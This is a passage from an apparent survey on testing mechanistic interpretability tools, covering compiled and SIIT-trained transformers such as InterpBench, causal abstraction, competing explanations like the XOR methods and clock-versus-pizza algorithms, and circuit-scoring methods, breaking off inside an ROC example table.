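Failure on a compiled network is fairly convincing evidence against a method that relies only on how transformers compute. For instance, Huang and colleagues' rewriting step works on a GPT-2-style transformer if its layer normalisation can be replaced with a simpler linear operation. A compiled network has no layer normalisation to replace, so if the step failed there, the method would probably be at fault.

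The argument is much less convincing for tools that learn from examples. Kabra and colleagues' model learned only from ordinarily trained networks. Tracr's weights, with attention scores multiplied by 100, would be unlike any in those examples, and the model could fail on them because they are unfamiliar, even if they are simple. Such a failure would still be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't show that the tool misinterprets trained networks.

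Success on compiled networks is even weaker evidence about trained ones. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked them to work out the program it runs. The models could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network. Both wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and correctly described how the network predicts where the ball will land. But when Astra read networks that the researchers had trained on three new games, it recovered the board layout and mostly missed how the games work.

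*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained image classifiers. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but often inferred their meaning from well-known datasets. For example, it described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. The comparison with Breakout is not entirely fair, because Ahmed's networks were about six times as large and Claude had no tools. Still, Claude would have received a perfect score on a benchmark made only of compiled networks.

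## Training a transformer to contain a chosen circuit

Designers make a semi-synthetic transformer by training a network as usual and penalising it whenever its parts don't behave like the steps of a chosen program. The main collection of these models is InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, which builds on an older method, *interchange intervention training* (IIT).

### Interchange intervention training

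Researchers normally use interchange interventions to test a finished network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, used them for training instead. Their method needs three things:

- a *high-level model*, which is the program that the network should implement (in InterpBench, usually a network compiled by Tracr);
- a *low-level network*, which is the one to train;
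- a map, Π, that assigns each variable in the high-level model to a part of the network. For frac_prevs, Π could assign the marks to the first MLP and the fractions to one head in the second layer.

Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Pick two inputs, a base b and a source s, and a high-level variable V.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but give V the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give Π(V) the value it has on the source.
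4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the high-level model's.

In the earlier resampling example, where the marks for x, a, c, x came from a, x, x, a, the high-level model outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, so the network should learn to do the same. Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on b when V has its value from s. With H for the high-level model and N for the network, the loss is

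L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

summed over pairs of inputs. Loss is any standard measure of how far apart two outputs are.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example, a network that computes AND. Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two internal units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. In the high-level model, h₁ should carry only the first input and h₂ only the second. If we take h₁ from a run on (1, 0) and h₂ from a run on (0, 1), the high-level model has two true values and outputs "true", but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". This combination lacks the leaks of 0.05 that push the sum past 1 when the input is (1, 1).

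The network matched the high-level model in 26 of 32 interventions, or 81.25%, across both units and all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. This percentage is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). A single training step on one mismatched pair raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

Geiger and colleagues aimed to improve networks rather than to build test cases for interpretability tools. In one experiment, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three to report. On combinations missing from the training data, an ordinarily trained network scored 0% and an IIT network scored 94%. A network trained on images with parts swapped scored 91%, so most of the gain did not require intervening inside the network.

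### Components outside the circuit

IIT never intervenes on components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate why this is a problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 by adding the outputs of three components, only one of which is in the circuit. Suppose that this component outputs 3x and the other two output x and 2 − x, so that the total is 3x + 2.

| Run on x = 1 | In the circuit | Outside | Outside | Output | Output required |
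|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing swapped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| First component taken from x = 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Second component taken from x = 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

IIT includes only the first two checks, and the network passes both. The third check shows that a component outside the circuit changes the answer. A benchmark that included this network would penalise a tool for listing that component, although there would be good reason to list it.

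*Strict IIT* (SIIT) adds the missing check. During training it also swaps a component U from outside the circuit and compares the result with y_b, the correct output for the base:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

In the third row the network outputs 8 instead of 5, so the squared error is 9, and training pushes the network towards giving the same output with or without the swap. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant. If the third component always outputs 2, swapping its output replaces 2 with 2 and adds no error.

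### The training recipe

A third loss, L_behaviour, is the ordinary task loss, which compares the network's output with the correct answer when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues updated the network three times per batch, once after each loss. They gave the first and third losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, with 10 used for frac_prevs. In a separate trial on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 usually worked best. Lower values gave components outside the circuit more influence, and higher values made the circuit less accurate.

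They trained each of their 16 main models until two accuracies reached 100%:

- IIA, the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the network and the high-level model agree;
- *strict interchange intervention accuracy* (SIIA), the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged.

They measured both on a random validation set a fifth the size of the training set, which had 20,000 to 120,000 inputs. A score of 100% therefore means they found no failures in that sample. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

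This recipe swaps only one outside component at a time, so two of them could learn to compensate for each other, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) pointed out this weakness in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. In their version, each outside component has a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so several are often swapped at once. They also added the three losses together and made one update per batch. This had worked badly before, but it succeeded once they made the optimiser give less weight to earlier steps.

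Gupta and colleagues adopted these changes for the 69 models they added later. Many of these models score slightly below 100%. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92% and an SIIA of 99.62%.

### The 86 models

InterpBench has 86 models, and 85 of them implement compiled RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining model performs the IOI task.

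The trained networks are larger than the compiled ones. A Tracr network usually has one or two attention heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues allowed up to four in the trained networks, so that some heads could lie outside the circuit. They assigned each head in the program to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer.

The IOI model shows that the method also works with a handwritten circuit. The model has six layers with four heads each, and its circuit is a much simpler version of the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. One step finds a name that occurs twice and outputs its first position. The next step marks that name for suppression, and the last raises the scores of all the other names. In the sentence about Mary and John, this suppresses "John" and leaves "Mary". Each step corresponds to a whole layer, so there is no ground truth about which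 head in the layer performs it.

### Checking the circuits

The IIA scores already show that components inside the circuit behave as they should. To check the components outside it, Gupta and colleagues measured each component's *node effect*, the share of input pairs for which swapping that component makes the output wrong:

effect(V) = share of pairs (b, s) with IntInv(N, b, s, V) ≠ y_b

For tasks with numerical outputs, they counted a change of 0.05 or more.

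In 11 of the 16 main models, every component in the circuit had an effect of 100%. Outside the circuit, most effects were zero and the largest was 9%, in the frac_prevs model. Networks trained with plain IIT did much worse, and several components outside their circuits had large effects. In the model that returns its input unchanged, a component in the reference circuit had an effect of 0%, so a tool that left it out would score lower even though the component seems to do nothing.

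A second measure, the normalised KL divergence, picks up changes too small to alter the answer. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let D be the divergence between the network's output and the correct output for the base. Then

d(V) = (D after the swap − D on the base) / (D on the source − D on the base)

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it did as much damage as replacing the whole input. On the five tasks Gupta and colleagues plotted, this measure also separated components inside the circuit from those outside it in SIIT networks, but not in IIT networks.

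They also ran the node-effect test on GPT-2 small, using the published IOI circuit. Components in that circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside had larger effects than some inside. They left out the first layer's MLP, which had an effect of 99.9% but had not been assigned to either group. These results differ greatly from those for the trained models, which is a good reason not to use a circuit found by hand as an answer key.

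### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinarily trained ones in two ways. First, they compared histograms of the weights in the frac_prevs network. Second, they ran ACDC at many settings. ACDC is an automatic method that removes edges one by one and keeps those that matter. After each run, they replaced the components ACDC had rejected with their averages and measured the network's accuracy. If two networks are alike, their accuracy should rise and fall at the same settings.

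| Compared with an ordinarily trained network | Tracr | SIIT | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weight histograms (0 = identical) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between accuracies (1 = perfect) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are clearly closer to ordinary ones than Tracr networks are. Networks trained with plain IIT are slightly closer, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support any claim. The weight histogram is weak evidence, because shuffling all the weights would destroy the network without changing the histogram. The accuracy comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers only five tasks, and its ordinary networks are also tiny.

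Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients of SIIT networks, which show how the output responds to small changes, were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100%. A tool that relies on gradients might do worse on these networks than on a language model for that reason alone.

### The results under zero ablation

SIIT trains with swapped values, so a fair check should use a different kind of ablation. Replacing one component at a time with its average value gave similar results to swapping. But replacing it with zero showed that at least one component outside the circuit had an effect in half of the 16 models.

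| Task | Largest effect outside the circuit, swapped | Largest effect outside the circuit, set to zero | Effects inside the circuit, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (frac_prevs) | 9% | 43% | 72% to 97% |
| Fraction of open brackets minus fraction of closed ones | 0% | 100% | 82% to 98% |
| Spam detection by keyword | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Odd or even word length | 0% | 0% | 30% |

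The bracket model is the worst case because half of the components outside its circuit changed at least 75% of the outputs. In the spam model, zero ablation had an effect only outside the circuit.

Constants probably explain much of this. A component that always adds 2 passes every swap test, but setting it to zero removes the 2. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuit with large effects varied little from input to input, though they could not explain a few others. They say the result may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

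Constants cannot explain another of their results, because replacing a component with its average preserves any constant. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks, and fell to 53% on the bracket task and 0% on frac_prevs. They point out that accuracy on frac_prevs rises to 84% if an error of up to 0.25 counts as correct, and to 99% at 0.5. But fractions lie between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 1/2 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5. The drops in accuracy may occur because small effects add up, because outside components cover for one another, or because averaging so many components at once puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, which is the explanation Gupta and colleagues give.

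The revised training seems to have helped. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested ten of the later models. When they replaced everything outside the reference circuit with values from other inputs, the circuit gave the same answer as the full network 97% to 100% of the time. In the model that reverses its input, however, an automatic method found equally large circuits that matched the network on every answer, while the reference circuit matched it on 97.8%.

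Zero ablation was unreliable here too. Geng and colleagues compared each reference circuit with altered circuits of the same size to check whether a standard faithfulness score ranked the circuit that better reproduced the network's answers higher. When ablation used values from other inputs, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9% of comparisons for any model. When ablation used zeros, this happened in up to 77% of comparisons.

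A reference circuit in InterpBench is therefore true only in a limited sense. It explains almost all of how the output changes when the input changes, but the rest of the network may still be active and necessary. A tool that reports a component outside the circuit because zeroing it breaks the network has found a real dependence, even though this is scored as an error.

### Limits of InterpBench

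Each model performs one small task, whereas a language model handles many at once. The models have too few features to show superposition, and Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping features.

InterpBench's ground truth also covers only whole components. An attention head has one part that determines which positions it reads from and another that determines what it copies, and SIIT does not control how the computation is split between them. Two networks could both pass every check and still use the same head differently. InterpBench therefore can't be used to check a tool's description of a head's inner parts.

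The lists of edges can also be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues trained and tested whole components, and a component in the circuit may affect the output through connections that the program doesn't mention. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed edges can leave out some of these contributions, so to reproduce the reference circuit's behaviour they kept every outgoing connection of every component in it. In one model, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. They excluded the IOI model because they could not resolve its circuit this way.

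Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early models and found that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the tasks the most robust. These included frac_prevs and the bracket task, the two that held up worst when Gupta and colleagues averaged out everything outside the circuit.

### Several circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the models more like language models by training several circuits into one network. They hoped this would produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to unrelated things. The four tasks were checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left brackets than right ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and keeping only the first occurrence of each token. The circuits shared MLPs but not attention heads. An extra token at the start of each input identified the task,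 and a spare head read it.

Combining tasks created new problems. If the tasks use different vocabularies, swapping the task token can leave the high-level model with tokens that don't exist in its new task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones. They also needed tasks that could share a loss function, which ruled out frac_prevs because its outputs are numbers rather than categories.

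They trained and released the combined networks but ran out of time to check them for polysemantic neurons or try sparse autoencoders on them. They also noticed that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the planned test couldn't show whether the autoencoder had missed them or SIIT had never put them there. Someone would need to check independently that the features exist before using such a network to judge a tool.

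### Later work

Researchers still use InterpBench and its training method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method on the 16 main models, and Khan and colleagues added descriptions of the components to 84 of the circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark, *MIB*, mostly on real language models, but they also trained their own IOI network with SIIT so that they could score edges against a known circuit. The network had six layers with four heads each, like Gupta and colleagues' version, and took 70 hours to train on one H100, a much faster processor than the one used for InterpBench.

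SIIT does not work reliably on every program. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed more examples to train a network that predicts circuits, so they applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench. Only 8 of the resulting models passed their quality check. Excluding the other 22 was sensible, since a wrong reference circuit is worse than none, but it probably biases the collection towards programs that are easy to train into a network. Tan and colleagues also write that they know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

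*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a different kind of ground truth that doesn't require implanting a circuit. The model learns from ordinary text, but its design allows only a fixed number of MLP neurons to be active at a time. Testers can see which neurons are active and check whether a tool such as a sparse autoencoder recovers them. This lets them test tools on natural language, which InterpBench's small programs don't allow. However, nobody chose the algorithm that the neurons carry out, so testing whether a tool has found the right algorithm still requires a network like those in InterpBench.

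## Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

Even when the network's mechanism is known, a tool may describe it differently from the reference answer. The tester then has to decide whether the two descriptions amount to the same mechanism. The logical function XOR is small enough to show what is at stake. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it:

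- the *exclusion method*: (a or b) and not (a and b)
- the *two-case method*: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

| Input | a or b | a and b | Exclusion output | a and not b | b and not a | Two-case output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two methods always give the same output, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. One such intervention takes the first intermediate value from a run on (1, 0), which is 1 in both methods, and puts it into a run on (1, 1). The exclusion method still has "a and b" equal to 1, so it outputs 0. The two-case method now has "a and not b" equal to 1, so it outputs 1.

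A single swap could easily fail to reveal this difference, because the two methods respond differently to this swap for only 6 of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs. If a tool labelled a network's "a and not b" value as "a or b", its predictions would still be right 62.5% of the time.

### Levels of agreement

An explanation can agree with a network in at least five ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

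1. **Same outputs on test inputs.** Both XOR methods pass for any network that computes XOR.
2. **Same outputs on every input, including the network's errors.** Shaw and colleagues' trained transformers got parity wrong on strings with more ones than any in training. A program that always gets parity right doesn't describe those networks, even if it matches them on every short string.
3. **Same intermediate values.** Each value in the explanation is present somewhere in the network. The network may not use it, though. A two-case network could also compute "a or b" in a neuron that no later step reads.
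4. **Same response to interventions.** Changing a value in the network has the effect that the explanation predicts.
5. **Same components.** The explanation also places each step in the right part of the network.

The order is not strict, because a tool that only locates circuits can name the right components without describing any steps.

Matching a network's errors is not always desirable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) considers a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as equal. An explanation that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but the simple algorithm, plus a note that the network makes a mistake, may be more useful for predicting what the network will do elsewhere. This issue affects real benchmarks because many of InterpBench's later models fall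 slightly short of 100% accuracy.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is the formal version of agreement under intervention. It compares a low-level model L, here the network, with a high-level model H, here the algorithm. One function, τ, translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

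τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for converting the group's activity into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no variable.

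Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of items. Two neurons in its first layer compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the first two items are equal, both neurons are 0. Otherwise, one of them is positive. The variable "the first two are equal" is therefore true when h₁ = h₂. Another pair of neurons does the same for the last two items, and the rest of the network compares the results.

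Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore allow an *alignment map*, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. They convert the activity into these coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. The map is usually a rotation. In earlier work on a network trained for hierarchical equality, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they could match them to sets of rotated coordinates. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network responds to swaps as the algorithm does.

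### Whether only one explanation fits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the usual expectation that there is only one explanation of how a network works, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR on slightly noisy inputs.

They searched in two directions. In one, they started from the network, listed its circuits and ran each one alone, which turned up 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, so that every gate's value followed from the gates before it. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

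The number is large partly because a neuron's activity can often be split into "true" and "false" at several different thresholds. If a neuron computes a + b for binary inputs, its activity is 0, 1 or 2. Counting both 1 and 2 as "true" makes it an "or" gate, while counting only 2 as "true" makes it an "and" gate.

Méloux and colleagues started from the algorithm, listing 56 formulas for XOR and testing two of them by hand. For each of the two, they looked for neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the formula predicted. Both formulas fitted the same network, and together they had 159 perfect placements among its neurons, not counting placements that were narrower versions of others. Agreement under intervention therefore did not identify a single algorithm or a single location for it.

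As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

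These networks are extreme cases because, apart from noise, they have only four possible inputs, so many different descriptions can agree on all of them. Sorting lists of ten numbers would provide many more inputs on which a false explanation could fail. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

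They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well, just as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more for a benchmark, because a tool could return a valid explanation and lose points for not matching the reference answer. Preferring the smallest circuit would not solve this, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

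### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Alignment maps create a related problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
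- Some state of each layer can produce any given output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Under these conditions, a complicated enough map can make every swap produce a state that gives the output the algorithm requires, so the map contains the algorithm regardless of what the network does.

The paper's experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. On a small network trained for hierarchical equality, rotations fitted the two-equalities algorithm well in early layers but much worse in the third. Flexible non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of the computation depended on the map. With the most complex map, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. On the IOI task, accuracy reached 100% for untrained language models, which cannot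 do the task.

However, the non-linear maps failed to fit a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, with accuracy staying at about 50%, probably because the maps were too small. On the IOI task, a map trained on some names had low accuracy when tested on other names.

One reply is to restrict the maps. The paper suggests allowing only linear ones when there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant variables along straight directions. In the largest language model tested, linear maps fitted the algorithm better as the model learned the task, as they should if the fit measures the model's own mechanism. But some networks store information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it.

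Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this makes every algorithm a good explanation. The sense is minimal because the map only lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. Their example is a circuit that computes the answer to hierarchical equality directly from all four items. It also computes whether the first two are equal, but does not use the result. Under a suitable map, this circuit counts as implementing the two-equalities algorithm, although "changing the first equality" then means rewriting the formula for the answer. They think a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a network that really compares the last two items should still work when those items are arrows instead of faces.

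Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026) with a thought experiment about a language model that outputs "is" or "are". The numbers here are added for illustration. One neuron is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, and no later part of the model uses it. Another is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and its sign determines the verb. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1).

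Swapping either neuron alone from "the woman" into "the man" leaves the verb singular. But a linear map can describe the same two neurons by their sum and their difference. Now swap only the sum:

sum taken from "the woman": 2 + (−1) = 1
difference kept from "the man": −2 − (−1) = −1

Converting back gives (0, 1), so the number neuron is now positive and the verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it. The map has joined two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*.

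Sutter and colleagues found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model that gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. Mueller and colleagues had proposed in their benchmark, MIB, that a model might carry a one from the units to the tens, but rotations had failed to find the carry. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map, and swapping the "carry" then changed the tens digit as predicted. When they removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8% right, compared with 99.1% when they removed random pairs of dimensions. The model may have compensated for the loss, as they acknowledge, but the result suggests that it hardly needs those dimensions for addition. Swapping the same "carry" could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. Both checks would be easy to add to a benchmark.

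### Clock and pizza

Researchers chose the competing algorithms in these examples, but networks trained on modular addition developed different ones by themselves. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 if there are 12 numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers, a and b, on a circle of p = 59 numbers.

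Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to it. The *clock* algorithm then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both equal 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line joining 2 and 8. The network then only has to identify the line, which requires absolute values instead of products.

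Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2π/p times a whole number learned in training. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and every pizza score is 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w.

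The two algorithms can therefore give the same answers with different scores, so designers of a benchmark that requires "the same outputs" should specify whether they mean answers or scores. To tell the networks apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for a network with fixed, equal attention, indicating the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer, indicating the clock. When they isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

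Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention the networks kept. Networks that kept little mostly used the pizza algorithm, those that kept more mostly used the clock, and some appeared to mix the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was smaller in deeper networks. They did not work out what the other networks were doing, so a benchmark that allowed only "clock" or "pizza" as answers would leave out most of these networks.

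Later papers disagree about how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the pizza algorithm's disc of midpoints is a linear projection of a torus, a doughnut shape that other networks learn for the same task. It also argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to produce outputs with a common geometry.

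These findings are compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results. The networks share a broad strategy but carry it out with different operations, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. An even more detailed description would include how the MLP doubles the midpoint's angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this doubling by running every input through the MLP, but did not explain how the MLP does it.

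### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so their method, Congruity, samples them:

1. Take network A and change only components outside its circuit. This gives a variant with the same mechanism.
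2. Check whether A's internal activity is closer to its variant's or to network B's. Closeness here means how well a linear function can convert one into the other.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat many times.

If A and B share an interpretation, each network's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. If they don't, it should nearly always be closer. With f as the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

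congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

This is 1 when f is one half and 0 when f is 1.

On Sun and Toneva's 600 networks for permutation detection, congruity was high for networks built from the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four procedures that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that look for duplicates. The method therefore detected broad similarity as well as exact matches. On the IOI task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier manual studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

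The method still depends on having the right circuit. If a published circuit is incomplete, some changes "outside" it will alter the mechanism, and the variants will no longer be fair samples. Linear similarity could also miss a shared algorithm if two networks encode its variables in very different ways. Benchmark designers may find the method most useful for confirming that networks meant to differ actually do, before using such pairs as a control.

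Sun and Toneva also show why equivalence must be judged at a fixed level of detail. If the interpretation is the complete network, only that exact network implements it. If the interpretation is a single box from input to output, every network with the same outputs implements it, so the two XOR methods count as the same.

### What a designer must fix in advance

The designer needs to fix the level of agreement, the unit of description and the allowed maps before running any tool. A tester who chooses them afterwards could turn many failures into passes, for example by trying more flexible maps until one fits.

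The level of agreement required should depend on what the tool is said to do. Correct outputs are enough for a program that only has to replace the network, but a tool that is said to have found the exclusion method should also predict the result of every swap.

How much detail an answer must get right depends on the unit of description, which could be a whole attention head, as in InterpBench, or part of one. The designer should also say whether a variable's encoding is part of the answer, since two networks may compute the same variable but encode it differently, as the original and compressed sort_unique networks seem to do.

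The maps a benchmark allows depend on how the designer made the network. Tracr gives every variable its own axes, so a tool shouldn't need a map unless the designer has rotated the axes to hide the variables, in which case rotations are enough. Trained networks may need more general linear maps. A benchmark that allows these should test each map on kinds of input the map wasn't trained on, and check whether the network still works when the dimensions the map found are removed.

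Even then, more than one explanation may pass. Networks this small let the designer test the obvious rivals before publishing the benchmark. For a network built to use the exclusion method, for example, one rival to test is the two-case method. If a rival passes every test, the designer should either accept it as correct in the answer key or add inputs or interventions that rule it out.

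## Scoring whether a tool finds the right components

Locating a circuit is the easiest of a tool's jobs to score, because testers can compare the tool's list of edges with a reference circuit. Ordinary language models have no trustworthy reference circuit, so testers usually measure faithfulness. The two scores can rank the same tools very differently.

### How the methods choose edges

Exact edge patching is the most direct way to measure an edge's importance. It replaces the edge's signal with the one from another input and measures how much the output changes. This requires a separate run of the network for every edge, which is too slow for a large model.

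ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) also tests edges one at a time, but it prunes as it goes. It starts from the full network and works backwards from the output, removing an edge if replacing it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, and the remaining edges form the circuit.

Subnetwork probing learns a mask, which assigns each component a number that controls how fully it is kept. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the network's output while keeping as few components as possible. An edgewise version learns a number for each edge.

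Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once, without replacing anything:

score = (a − a′) × slope

Here a is the edge's signal on the normal input and a′ is its signal on the other input. The slope is how fast the output changes with the signal, measured on the normal input. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all edges.

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between a′ and a. Suppose a signal is 4 on the normal input and 0 on the other. The output rises one for one with the signal up to 2.5 and is flat after that. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers the output by 2.5, but the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

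EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) fixes much of this by averaging the slope over several points along the way. The slopes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/2, so the score is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Using more points would bring the score closer to 2.5.

### The area under the ROC curve

Each of these methods has a setting that controls the size of its circuit, and comparing methods at a single setting could favour one by accident. Testers therefore often score the whole ranking of edges, using the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

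A small frac_prevs network might have one MLP that marks each "x" and one head that averages the marks. Counting the input and output, it has four nodes and six possible edges. If the head attends evenly to all positions so far, three of these edges form the reference circuit. A tool might give the edges the following scores.

| Edge | Score | In the reference circuit? | Share of true edges so far | Share of false edges so far |
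|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | 0.9 | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| MLP to head | 0.8 | Yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| Input to output | 0.6 | No | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Head to output | 0.5 | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
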